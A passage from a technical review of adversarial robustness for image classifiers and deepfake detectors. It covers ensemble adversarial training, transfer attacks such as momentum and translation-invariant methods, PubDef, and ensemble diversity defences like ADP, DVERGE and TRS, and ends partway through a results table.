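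The attack itself also got better, which may be a more benign cause of part of the rise. With ensemble training, a one-step attack reached 13% of the best known loss when there were three source models and 18% when there were four, up from 7%. It reached 19% on an ordinary Inception v3. The four-source network therefore masked its gradient almost as little as an undefended one, and the gradient was again useful to an attacker. On both ensemble-trained Inception v3 networks, two gradient steps also did more damage than a random step followed by one gradient step, whereas the reverse was true of the 2016 network.

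The fourth source is an imperfect test because adding it also reduced the share of attacks on the network itself. Smaller experiments on MNIST distinguish the two effects better. Tramèr and colleagues trained four designs, A to D, first on their own FGSM attacks, then with one frozen source of the same design, and then with three frozen sources of different designs. A single source of the same design separates the attacks from the network being trained but adds very little variety. These are the average error rates over 12 black-box attacks with ε = 0.3.

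| Design | Own attacks only | One frozen source | Three frozen sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (convolutional) | 7.7% | 5.2% | 4.3% |
| B (convolutional, with input dropout) | 5.5% | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| C (convolutional) | 18.7% | 10.7% | 8.4% |
| D (fully connected) | 23.5% | 28.0% | 15.6% |

Adding one frozen source gave A and C most of their improvement, as the separation account predicts. These designs also had the worst masking. When each was trained on its own attacks, a one-step attack on it reached about 0% of the best known loss. B gained almost nothing from frozen sources. It had less masking to begin with, and its training used input dropout, which randomly deletes part of each image. Tramèr and colleagues think this varies the attacks much as extra sources would.

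Design D fits this pattern less well. It is nearly linear, so it had little gradient masking to remove. Training with one frozen source made it worse, but training with three made it much better, so the benefit came from variety. Using a separate source probably repairs gradient masking, and variety can matter more where there is little masking. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so some of the differences could be chance.

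Tramèr and colleagues also counted the independent directions in which each network could be attacked. Around each of 500 correctly classified ImageNet images, they searched for up to 100 mutually perpendicular perturbations that each fooled the network. The ordinary Inception v3 had more than 50 such directions for 30% of images. For the network trained on its own attacks, with budgets of 10 or more on the 0–255 scale, the search found none around about 80% of images and 90 or more around most of the rest. The search follows the network's gradient, so finding none may only mean that the gradient pointed the wrong way. With ensemble training, only a small fraction of images had many such directions. This result is easier to trust because that network's gradients were more informative.

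### The NIPS 2017 competition

A defence's developers may not think of the attack that breaks it. To get a more independent test, the research group Google Brain ran a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference in which some teams submitted attacks and others submitted defences. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. The organisers ran every attack on a set of ImageNet-like photographs and tested every defence on the resulting images. An attack scored each time it fooled a defence, and a defence scored each time it classified an attacked image correctly. The final round used 5,000 photographs that the organisers had kept secret. According to the paper, ensemble training largely overcomes adversarial training's tendency to learn gradient masking.

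Tramèr and colleagues entered their Inception ResNet v2 as a baseline, and it came first among 70 submissions in the first development round. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the attacks, against 89.9% for the runner-up. The photographs were deliberately easy to classify. The network classified 97.9% of the unaltered ones correctly, so the attacks lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points on average.

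Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the final submissions built on it. The second-placed team randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to the released network, and scored 92.4%. The winners, who beat 106 other teams with a score of 95.3%, trained a separate network to remove perturbations from the image. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) describes their system, which averages the outputs of four classifiers, two of which had gone through ensemble adversarial training.

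Some of the submitted attacks cut the winning defence's accuracy to as little as 11.8%, which its average score did not show. An attacker would choose the most effective attack, so worst-case accuracy is a more useful measure than the average. The entry with the highest worst-case accuracy randomly perturbed each image before giving it to the released network. It kept at least 53.6% accuracy against every attack, including white-box attacks on the released network.

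### Attacks that transfer better

The same competition produced the first of the attacks that undid these results. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) presents the method that won both attack contests, one for causing any wrong answer and one for causing a particular wrong answer. It is a multi-step attack that keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the total instead of the latest gradient:

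$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1}, \qquad
x^{t+1} = x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The decay factor $\mu$ controls how much weight earlier gradients get, and the winners set it to 1. Dividing each gradient by its size stops any one step from dominating. The winners also attacked eight networks together by averaging their raw outputs (logits) and computing the gradient of the loss on that average. The eight included all three networks from Tramèr's team. Many defences in the competition used one of those three as a component, so they faced an attack computed partly on their own networks.

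Multi-step attacks had transferred badly because a long search on one network finds a perturbation that exploits peculiarities other networks do not share. Momentum addresses this problem. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared the problem to overfitting and applied a standard remedy, varying the data. At each step, with probability one half, their attack enlarges the image to a random size between 299 and 329 pixels across and pads it with zeros to 330. It then computes the gradient on the resulting image. The perturbation has to work across many sizes and positions, so it cannot rely on fine details of one network's response. The second-placed defence had used the same random resizing and padding.

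Attacks made with a single source network still did not break the ensemble-trained networks. The best attack by Xie and colleagues, which combined random resizing with momentum and used a 152-layer ResNet as its source, fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 19.0% of images at ε = 15/255, compared with 2.8% for a plain multi-step attack from the same source. With six source networks, the combined attack fooled Inception ResNet v2 on 39.4% of images and the two Inception v3 networks on 44.6% and 44.5%. But the six sources always included the other two networks from Tramèr's team, so the attacker had access to networks closely related to the target.

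Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, did without that help. They looked for perturbations that keep working when the image shifts by a few pixels. Shifts of up to 7 pixels in each direction give 15 × 15 = 225 versions of an image, and computing a gradient for each would be slow. A classifier responds almost identically to an image and a slightly shifted copy, however, so one gradient can stand in for all 225. The attacker shifts that gradient 225 ways and takes a weighted average, which is the same as blurring it with a 15 × 15 kernel $W$. For a one-step attack, this gives

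$$x^{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(W * \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $*$ stands for the blurring operation (convolution). The blur adds almost nothing to the cost. With an ordinary Inception v3 as the source, it alone raised FGSM's success rate on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 7.0% to 22.3%.

Dong and colleagues suggested that defended networks use different parts of an image from ordinary ones, so a perturbation aimed precisely at the regions an ordinary network uses will miss those a defended network uses. They supported this with maps of the regions that several networks relied on for an example image. The maps make the explanation plausible, but they do not show that this difference protected the defended networks.

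Their strongest results came from jointly attacking four networks that had no adversarial training, at ε = 16/255. The table gives the share of 1,000 images from the competition's development set that each ensemble-trained network misclassified.

| Attack on four ordinary networks | Inception v3, three sources | Inception v3, four sources | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 27.5% | 23.7% | 13.4% |
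| Momentum | 50.5% | 48.3% | 32.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 66.0% | 63.3% | 45.9% |
| Random resizing and padding, with blurred gradients | 84.8% | 82.7% | 78.0% |

The attack in the first row is close to the kind the networks trained on, and the Inception ResNet v2 still resists it well. In the last row, the attacker has the same information and budget, and only the search has improved. The theorem's condition excludes this case, in which a future attack is much stronger than the training attacks, but such an attack appeared in less than two years.

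The same attack also worked against the competition's leading defences, with a success rate of 82.6% against the winning denoiser, 81.4% against the second-placed entry and 83.1% against the third. A year earlier, the combined attack from Xie and colleagues had fooled the denoiser on only 20.0% of images. Much of the difference probably comes from the set-up, because their test used other source networks and drew budgets at random between 4 and 16. At the full budget, with the four ordinary networks as sources, random resizing and padding fooled the denoiser 57.7% of the time without the blur and 82.6% with it.

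In April 2020, Tramèr and colleagues amended their paper to report this later work. They described an attack by Wu and colleagues (2020) as the best to date. This attack makes more use of gradients that pass through a network's skip connections (links that bypass some of its layers). It left Tramèr and colleagues' most robust ImageNet network with 22% accuracy at ε = 16/255. The strongest attack from Dong and colleagues had already left the network with the same accuracy on the competition images.

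According to the amendment, ensemble training still makes a network harder to attack, and experiments by Xie and colleagues support this. Their combined attack, made with six source models, fooled an ordinary Inception ResNet v2 on 80.7% of images and the ensemble-trained one on 39.4%. But researchers originally took attacks from other models because nobody had made multi-step training work on ImageNet. By 2020 researchers had done so, and Tramèr and colleagues wrote that multi-step training had superseded their results against both black-box and white-box attackers.

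## Choosing the source models and the attacks

A company that keeps its model's parameters secret may not want to use PGD training, because it lowers clean accuracy. In *PUBDEF* (2023), Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues returned to frozen source models for such a defender and worked out which ones to use.

### An attacker limited to public models

Sitawarin and colleagues assume an attacker who downloads models that other people have published for the same task, computes attacks on them and sends the results to the target. The attacker cannot train a new model or query the target often enough to estimate its gradient. They leave query attacks to other safeguards, such as rate limits.

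With $s$ public models and $a$ attack algorithms, the attacker has $s \times a$ options, so the contest is a finite game. In a small version with four public models and PGD as the only attack, the defender trained four networks, each on attacks from a different source, and measured every network against every source. Each network did well against its own source. If both sides pick at random with the best possible probabilities, the defender averages 73.0% accuracy. A single network trained on all four sources did much better, with accuracies of 96.3%, 90.4%, 94.6% and 96.0% against them.

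PubDef therefore trains one network, on the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i \pi_i\, L(\theta, x^{\text{adv}}_i, y)\Big],$$

where $x^{\text{adv}}_i$ is the image attacked with the $i$-th pairing of source and algorithm, and the weights $\pi_i$ add up to 1. The attacks are 10-step PGD, all computed on the frozen sources.

### Which sources to include

Sitawarin and colleagues found that a source's training procedure mattered more than its architecture. They sorted public models into four groups: ordinary models, models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, models trained against ℓ2 attacks, and models trained to withstand corruptions such as blur. The defender then

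1. takes the most robust public model from each of the three robust groups, plus any ordinary model;
2. measures the defence against attacks from every public model;
3. swaps a chosen source for another from its group if the other's attacks do much more damage.

This led to no swaps on CIFAR-10 and one each on ImageNet and CIFAR-100 (a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes). The defender used three sources for those two datasets because they had no suitable ℓ2 models. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy under the most damaging of 264 transferred attacks, which pair each of 24 public models with each of 11 algorithms. The two rows with random sources are averages over many networks.

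| Sources used in training | Clean accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One selected from each group | 96.1% | 88.6% |
| The same, without the ordinary model | 95.4% | 83.4% |
| The same, without the ℓ∞ model | 95.3% | 80.6% |
| The same, without the ℓ2 model | 95.0% | 60.1% |
| The same, without the corruption model | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| One at random from each group | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Four at random, groups may repeat | 95.2% | 62.9% |

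Dropping a group also leaves only three sources, so Sitawarin and colleagues repeated the test with a replacement from another group. The ranking stayed the same, though the penalty for omitting the corruption model shrank considerably. Using all 24 public models instead of four raised robust accuracy by only about one point and lowered clean accuracy by about one point.

A network trained only on the ℓ2 source kept over 80% accuracy against the ℓ∞ group, while training on an ℓ∞ source gave little protection against the ℓ2 group. A defender who can use only one or two sources should probably start with the ℓ2 and corruption models.

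### Already defended sources

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* used a defended network as the source model in 2017, because multi-step attacks transfer well between defended networks. In cascade adversarial training, the developer trains one defended network, computes multi-step attacks on it, and adds them to the training data of a second network. The second network also trains on one-step attacks, which take less computation. An extra penalty pulls the network's internal representation of each attacked image towards that of the clean image.

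The hope was that the second network would learn to avoid the first network's weaknesses. Attacks from an ordinary network might not expose those weaknesses, because such attacks had little effect on Mądry and colleagues' defended network.

Cascade training achieved little against white-box attackers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which re-tested many published defences, cites the 16% accuracy that the cascade paper reported at a budget of 0.015 (about 4/255). PGD training gives over 70% at the same budget. The cascade paper's figure came from a strong optimisation-based attack, and the re-test could not lower it.

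### Weighting the attacks

Once the defender has chosen the sources, the weights $\pi_i$ remain open. Sitawarin and colleagues compared several rules:

- Random: use one source–attack pair per training step.
- All: use every pair with equal weight.
- Top-k: use only the *k* pairs with the highest loss on the current network.
- Dynamic: give each pair a weight that follows a running average of its loss or of the network's accuracy on it.

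The choice made little difference on CIFAR-10, where worst-case accuracy ranged from 86.1% to 88.9%, but more on ImageNet, where it ranged from 57.3% to 63.0%. Top-1 came last on ImageNet, although it resembles the min-max objective most closely, and weighting by the running loss came first. Perhaps a network that trains only on the attack that is currently hardest becomes less robust to the others.

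### Results against white-box-trained networks

Sitawarin and colleagues compared against the most robust published white-box-trained network with the same architecture. Each cell shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under the worst of the 264 attacks.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best white-box training | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% / 0.0% | 85.3% / 68.8% | 96.1% / 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.5% / 0.0% | 68.8% / 32.8% | 76.2% / 50.8% |
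| ImageNet | 80.4% / 0.0% | 63.0% / 36.2% | 78.6% / 63.0% |

PubDef trained on only three or four of these attacks. Against those alone, its accuracy was 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 70.6% on ImageNet, and including the other 260 or so lowered its accuracy by 1.7 and 7.6 points. Those other attacks were partly seen, because the swapping step measures the defence against every public model. That step changed nothing on CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result is cleaner evidence of how PubDef handles attacks it did not train on.

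Sitawarin and colleagues suspect that transferred attacks occupy only a small part of the space within the perturbation budget, so a few examples cover most of that part. Perturbations from different ℓ∞-trained sources point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.23. But the average is only 0.04 for ordinary sources, so their idea does not explain why one ordinary source protects against so many others.

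PubDef is weak outside its threat model. White-box PGD reduces its accuracy to 0%. Square, a query attack, tries random square-shaped changes and checks how the model's confidence changes. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 Square queries reduce PubDef's accuracy to 8.8%, compared with 67.3% for the white-box-trained network. Adding random noise to inputs makes such queries less informative. With the same noise on both networks, PubDef reached 79.8% under attack and the white-box-trained network 78.9%, and PubDef was still about four points better on clean images. Sitawarin and colleagues concede that an attacker who can gather data and train a private source model may also get around the defence.

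The method takes fairly little compute. If one epoch of white-box adversarial training takes time $T$, generating all the attacks takes about $16T$, and each epoch of PubDef's Random rule then takes $0.2T$. A 50-epoch run therefore takes about $26T$, compared with $50T$ for white-box adversarial training. The 200 epochs used on CIFAR-10 take about $56T$ instead of $200T$. Later runs can reuse the stored attacks.

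### Varying sources and attacks in deepfake detection

Sitawarin and colleagues varied the source models but trained only on PGD. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), Serrano, Umlil and Thomas varied both the source models and the attacks for detectors that classify face images as real or fake. They used five detector designs and three attacks (FGSM, PGD and FPBA), with a perturbation budget of 9/255. FPBA targets deepfake detectors and also manipulates an image's frequency content.

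One study compared eleven strategies for training deepfake detectors. The strategies used one, two or all three attacks, and the source models had either the same design as the detector or several different designs. Each detector was trained from scratch on the FaceForensics++ dataset, with 80% clean and 20% adversarial images. Because the adversarial share was fixed, strategies with more attacks or source models had fewer examples from each.

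The table gives attack success rates averaged over three attacks and five detectors. "Own" and "several" refer to the designs of the source models used in training, and the column headings refer to the attacker's source model.

| Training attacks | Same design | Other design | New dataset, same design | New dataset, other design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD, own | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
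| PGD, several | 16.1% | 14.4% | 55.7% | 54.1% |
| FGSM, own | 31.5% | 37.1% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| FGSM, several | 31.0% | 25.1% | 58.8% | 55.7% |
| FPBA, own | 28.6% | 44.3% | 47.5% | 51.7% |
| FPBA, several | 32.2% | 25.9% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
| All three, own | 1.1% | 20.1% | 59.1% | 60.8% |
| All three, several | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

Training on PGD examples from several designs cut the success rate of attacks made with other designs from 34.2% to 14.4%, without using more adversarial data. Adding the other two attacks reduced it to 6.2%. On clean FaceForensics++ images, the detectors' AUC, the probability of scoring a random fake as more suspicious than a random real image, fell only slightly, from 95.4% without adversarial training to 94.3% with the most varied mixture.

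These success rates make the defences look somewhat stronger than they are. Serrano and colleagues computed every test attack on the original, undefended detectors, whose designs also supplied the training attacks. The "same design" column is therefore a white-box test only for detectors without adversarial training, and the 1.1% is little evidence of how often an attacker who has the retrained detector's parameters would succeed.

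Adversarial training hardly helped on Celeb-DF-V2, a dataset made with a different face-swapping method. Training on PGD examples from several model designs left the attack success rate near 55%, about the same as for undefended detectors. Only the images had changed, since the attackers' source models and the detectors had all trained on FaceForensics++. The success rate includes images that the detectors get wrong without any attack, and guessing between two balanced classes would also be wrong half the time. The attacked detectors therefore did about as well as guessing, with or without adversarial training.

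Detectors trained on a single attack mostly learned to resist that attack. After the five detectors were trained on PGD examples made against their own design, PGD succeeded against each of them less than 0.5% of the time, but FGSM still succeeded on 7% to 43% of images, depending on the detector. Serrano and colleagues think the detectors learn the traces that a particular attack leaves, as networks did in the earlier work on label leaking.

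They also trained detectors on two attacks and tested them on the third. Comparing the results with those for undefended detectors shows how much protection carried over to the attack left out of training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Other design: undefended → trained | New dataset, other design: undefended → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM and FPBA | PGD | 89.8% → 39.5% | 66.7% → 72.9% |
| PGD and FPBA | FGSM | 56.5% → 38.9% | 49.2% → 56.5% |
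| PGD and FGSM | FPBA | 59.9% → 39.9% | 51.5% → 66.2% |

Training on two attacks gave useful protection against the third on familiar data, but it made the detectors more vulnerable in all three cases on the new dataset. A defender who expects unfamiliar images should test on them before relying on adversarial training.

### Average loss or worst loss

FGSM, PGD and FPBA all worked within the same ℓ∞ budget. A defender may also want to resist attacks with different kinds of budget, such as a few large pixel changes (ℓ1) or a small rotation. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proposed two ways to train on $n$ attacks $A_1, \dots, A_n$ at once:

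$$L_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, A_i(x), y)
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
L_{\text{max}} = \max_{i}\, L(\theta, A_i(x), y).$$

Suppose an ℓ∞ attack on an image reaches a loss of 2.0 and an ℓ1 attack reaches 0.4. Average-loss training uses both examples, for a loss of 1.2, while worst-loss training uses only the ℓ∞ example, for a loss of 2.0. Both methods must run every attack before they can compute the loss.

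The two objectives can also rank networks differently. Suppose two networks are tested on ten images under two attacks. Network A fails on images 1–3 under the first attack and on images 4–6 under the second, while network B fails on images 1–4 under both. Average error is 30% for A and 40% for B. But an attacker who can choose the attack for each image fools A on 60% of images and B on only 40%, so worst loss is the better objective if the aim is security.

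Neither rule made networks as robust to an attack as training against that attack alone. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, training against several kinds of perturbation usually led to 5–10% additional error compared with training against each alone.

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that some conflict between resisting ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks is unavoidable in a simple two-class problem. One strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features each lean slightly towards it. If there are 10,000 weak features with an average lean of 0.02, an ℓ∞ attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 reverses the lean of all the weak ones but hardly affects the strong one. An ℓ1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature, but can shift the sum of the weak ones, about 200, by at most 2. A classifier must therefore rely on the strong feature to resist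 the ℓ∞ attacker and on the weak ones to resist the ℓ1 attacker. No classifier for this problem can average less than 50% error over the two attacks, which is no better than guessing. Real images need not behave this way, but the measured trade-offs also suggest a conflict.

Gradient masking was a further problem on MNIST. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks seemed to resist all three, but attacks that do not use gradients cut its accuracy to 52%. Training with multi-step attacks had not prevented the masking. The network had learned features from the ℓ∞ attacks that masked the gradients the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks rely on.

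*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) improved on this with multi steepest descent, which compares the possible ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 moves at every step of the attack and takes the one that raises the loss most. Worst-loss training instead runs each attack to the end and then compares the results. Multi steepest descent reached 58.4% robust accuracy on MNIST against an attacker free to choose among the three norms, an improvement of over 15% on worst-loss training. It was also less sensitive to hyperparameters. Worst-loss training exceeded 40% robust accuracy in only a tenth of the settings tried, and average-loss training was even more sensitive.

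Attackers can also mix perturbations, for example by using half the budget for a rotation and half for pixel noise. Tramèr and Boneh found that such mixtures did more damage than either perturbation alone. Mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 noise did not strengthen the attack by a comparable amount on CIFAR-10. A defender who trains on both rotations and pixel noise should therefore also test combinations of them.

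### Attackers who combine many sources

Attackers also choose source models and can compute one perturbation on many of them together, as defenders sometimes do. In *Robust Ensemble Morph Detection with Domain Generalization*, Kashiani, Sami and colleagues (2022) trained a detector of blended passport photographs on ten kinds of attack, optimising examples to fool three networks jointly.

How much an attacker gains from more sources was unclear until recently, because most attacks used fewer than five. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, went up to 64 ordinary ImageNet models at a budget of 8/255. Their attack had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder than causing any error. Its success rate followed

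$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where $T$ is the number of sources and $\alpha$ and $C$ depend on the target and the set-up. Each doubling of $T$ therefore adds about the same number of points. The pattern must flatten eventually, since success cannot exceed 100%.

The same pattern appeared against defended targets, including an ensemble-trained network. Adding sources raised the attack's success rate by more than 20% against adversarially trained models and by more than 70% against the denoiser that won the 2017 competition. Averaging the gradients of so many models did not work because the gradients pointed in conflicting directions and cancelled out, so Liu and colleagues needed an optimiser that searches for perturbations on which the models agree.

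Attacking with a large collection of source models need not take much computation. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew four models at random from a pool of twenty at each step of the attack. With momentum and a perturbation limit of 16/255, this fooled the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 on 89.6% of images, compared with 69.1% for four fixed models with the same computation. Using all twenty at every step reached 95.2% but took five times the computation. A defender could use the same sampling method to generate stronger attacks for training.

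PubDef has been tested against only a mild version of this attacker. Sitawarin and colleagues built three combinations of four public models and ran all 11 algorithms on each. The best of these attacks left PubDef with 91.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and was weaker than the best attack from a single source model. Conflicting gradients may be part of the reason, since each combination mixed all four groups of models. Sitawarin and colleagues left more sophisticated combinations to later work.

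White-box adversarial training holds up reasonably well against a larger combination of source models. In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) attacked CIFAR-10 networks using ten source models and the kind of optimiser that Liu and colleagues recommend. An ordinary network with default settings had 0% accuracy under this transferred attack, whereas their comparison implies that an adversarially trained network had about 69%, and about 68% under a 500-query attack. Lowering the ordinary network's learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised its accuracy under the transferred attack to 48%, but reduced its accuracy on clean images by 12 points and its accuracy under the query attack from 26% to 13%. Zimmer and Karame explain that a less smooth loss surface matches the attacker's source models less well, but also leaves adversarial examples closer to the original image, where a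 query attack can find them. A defender who tests only with transferred attacks could therefore overestimate the robustness of a network with a rougher loss surface.

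## Training several models to be defended together

In ensemble adversarial training, the other models only supply attacks for training a single classifier. But "ensemble" can also mean several models that the developer deploys together, combining their answers by vote. The developer can train these models jointly so that an attack on one fails on the others. Each model could then remain as accurate and as easy to fool as an ordinary network, provided the same attack does not fool them all.

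### When a vote helps

Ensembles usually vote by averaging their members' probabilities. Suppose an attacked picture of a dog makes one of three members give "cat" 0.95 and "dog" 0.05, while the other two still give "dog" 0.8 and "cat" 0.1. The averages are 0.55 for "dog" and 0.38 for "cat", so the ensemble is right. If the attack also moves the second member to 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the averages become 0.65 for "cat" and 0.32 for "dog", and the ensemble is wrong. Averaging therefore helps only if attacks that fool one member rarely fool the others.

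Low transfer between models is not enough to protect an ensemble against a white-box attacker. For example, if one linear classifier uses only the left half of the image and another uses only the right half, an attack computed on one never affects the other. But an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε, so the attacker can run both attacks at once at full strength, and the pair is no more robust than its members.

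### What transfer depends on

*TRS* (2021) gives an upper limit on how often one perturbation fools two members, $F$ and $G$. Transfer here means that both classify the clean image correctly and both give the attacked image the wrong label that the attacker chose. For an ℓ2 budget of ε,

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+\overline{S}}{2}}\right)-\beta\varepsilon^2}.$$

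The numerator is the sum of the two members' average losses on clean images. In the denominator, $\ell_{\min}$ is either member's smallest loss for the attacker's label on any clean image, and $B$ is the greatest length of either gradient. $\overline{S}$ is the highest cosine similarity between the two gradients on any input. The smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast a gradient can change as the input changes, so a smaller $\beta$ means a smoother model. The bound holds only if the denominator is positive.

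The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, which is the best alignment one direction can have with both. It is 1 for identical gradients and 0.71 for perpendicular ones. For example, with average losses of 0.1, $\ell_{\min}=5$, $\varepsilon B=1$ and $\beta\varepsilon^2=0.5$, the bound is 8.0% for identical gradients and 7.2% for perpendicular ones. Halving the length of the perpendicular gradients lowers it to 5.5%. If the members are less smooth, so that $\beta\varepsilon^2=2.5$, the bound rises to 25% even with perpendicular gradients of the original length.

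Smoothness matters because two members' gradients can be perpendicular at an image but point the same way a little further out. The paper also proves a lower bound showing that smooth members with similar gradients must share some attacks.

The upper bound is a fragile guarantee because it uses extreme values over all inputs, so a single ambiguous image can make the denominator negative. It is more useful as a guide to what training should penalise.

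### ADP: varying the wrong answers

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which leaves each member's top answer alone but makes the members differ in the probabilities they give to the wrong labels. For a picture of a dog, one member might spread its remaining probability over car, frog and ship, and another over plane, truck and cat. An attack that pushes the first member towards "frog" should then work less well on the second.

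To measure this variety, ADP takes each member's probabilities for the wrong labels, scales them to length 1 and makes them the columns of a matrix $\tilde{M}$. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{k} L_k \;-\; \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\bar{p}) \;-\; \beta_{\text{ADP}} \log\det\big(\tilde{M}^{\top}\tilde{M}\big),$$

where $L_k$ is the ordinary loss of member $k$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{ADP}}$ set the strength of the added terms. The determinant is 1 when the columns are perpendicular and 0 when two members have the same pattern. $\mathcal{H}(\bar{p})$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and it rewards leaving some probability on wrong labels. Without it, the best solution puts all the probability on the correct label and leaves the determinant term nothing to vary.

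Pang and colleagues trained ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10. Under 10-step PGD, ADP raised accuracy from 23.4% to 48.4% at ε = 0.01 (about 2.5/255) and from 6.6% to 30.4% at ε = 0.02, without reducing clean accuracy. Using the entropy term alone gave 43.2% and 26.8%, so most of the gain came from a term that works much like label smoothing. However, they found that this term also made the members considerably more varied.

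The attack was too weak to support these results. It took 10 steps of ε/10 from a random starting point, so it could move each pixel by at most ε. A pixel that started near one edge of the budget could not reach the other, almost 2ε away. When *TRS* repeated the test with 50 steps, ADP's accuracy was 9.0% at ε = 0.01 and 0.1% at ε = 0.02. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry also attacked ADP in their 2020 study of adaptive attacks, which they tailored to individual defences. *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites that study as evidence that such ensembles remain highly vulnerable.

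In their own measurements at ε = 0.03, between 60% and 70% of attacks on one ADP member also fooled another, which may explain this result. ADP makes the members' predictions differ on training images, but this evidently does little to make them react differently to attacked ones.

### GAL: separating the gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, penalised similar gradients directly. Their Gradient Alignment Loss (GAL) lowers the cosine similarity

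$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L_i(x,y),\ \nabla_x L_j(x,y)\big)$$

between pairs of members $i$ and $j$. If the gradients point in different directions, the members should have fewer adversarial examples in common.

This did not work reliably in the tests by Yang and colleagues. More than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three GAL members. *TRS* also objects that the cosine can go as low as −1, at which point the penalty rewards members that contradict each other.

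### DVERGE: learning from another member's weak features

Yang and colleagues started from the idea that networks rely partly on non-robust features, patterns that help predict the label but mean nothing to people and change under small perturbations. Ordinary networks tend to learn the same ones, which would explain why attacks transfer. DVERGE tries to give each member different weak features. It begins with networks trained on clean images and then, for each batch, does the following:

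1. Pair each image $x$ with a randomly chosen image $x_s$, whose label is $y_s$.
2. For each member $j$, alter $x_s$ within a budget until a chosen layer of that member responds to it much as it does to $x$.
3. Train every other member $i$ to give the altered image the label $y_s$, which is still what it shows.

Suppose $x$ is a cat and $x_s$ a ship. Step 2 produces a picture that still looks like a ship but has the features that member 1 associates with the cat. Members 2 and 3 then learn to call it a ship, so they stop relying on those features. In symbols, the altered image is

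$$x'_j = \underset{z:\ \|z-x_s\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\ \big\|f_j^{\,l}(z)-f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\|_2^2,$$

where $f_j^{\,l}$ is the output of layer $l$ in member $j$. Member $i$ minimises the average of $\sum_{j\ne i} L_i(x'_j, y_s)$.

Each member therefore trains on adversarial examples made against the others. Every member serves as a source and keeps changing during training, unlike the frozen sources that Tramèr and colleagues used. A member never trains on attacks against itself, so it can keep its own non-robust features as long as the others use different ones. This preserves clean accuracy, though training takes about as much computation as ordinary adversarial training.

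Transfer fell sharply, with only 3–6% of successful attacks on one member also fooling another at ε = 0.03. Adding more members consistently improved robustness, while the benefit was less clear for the other methods. But Yang and colleagues concede that DVERGE remains quite weak against white-box attacks and large transferred perturbations, as the example with the two halves of an image suggests. Every member still has weaknesses, and a white-box attacker can look for a perturbation that exploits several at once.

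### TRS: separate gradients and smooth members

TRS (short for "transferability reduced smooth") applies the bound directly. For each pair of members, it adds this penalty to the ordinary training loss:

$$\lambda_a\left|\cos\big(\nabla_x L_F,\nabla_x L_G\big)\right| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\|\hat{x}-x\|_\infty\le r}\Big(\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_F\|_2+\|\nabla_{\hat{x}} L_G\|_2\Big).$$

The absolute value makes perpendicular gradients the best outcome, which avoids the problem with GAL. The second part uses PGD to find the point within distance $r$ of the image where the gradients are longest, then penalises their length there. The weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ balance the two parts.

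*TRS* compares the methods under white-box attacks on the whole ensemble. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies, with 50 steps for PGD.

| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 19.2% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 63.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
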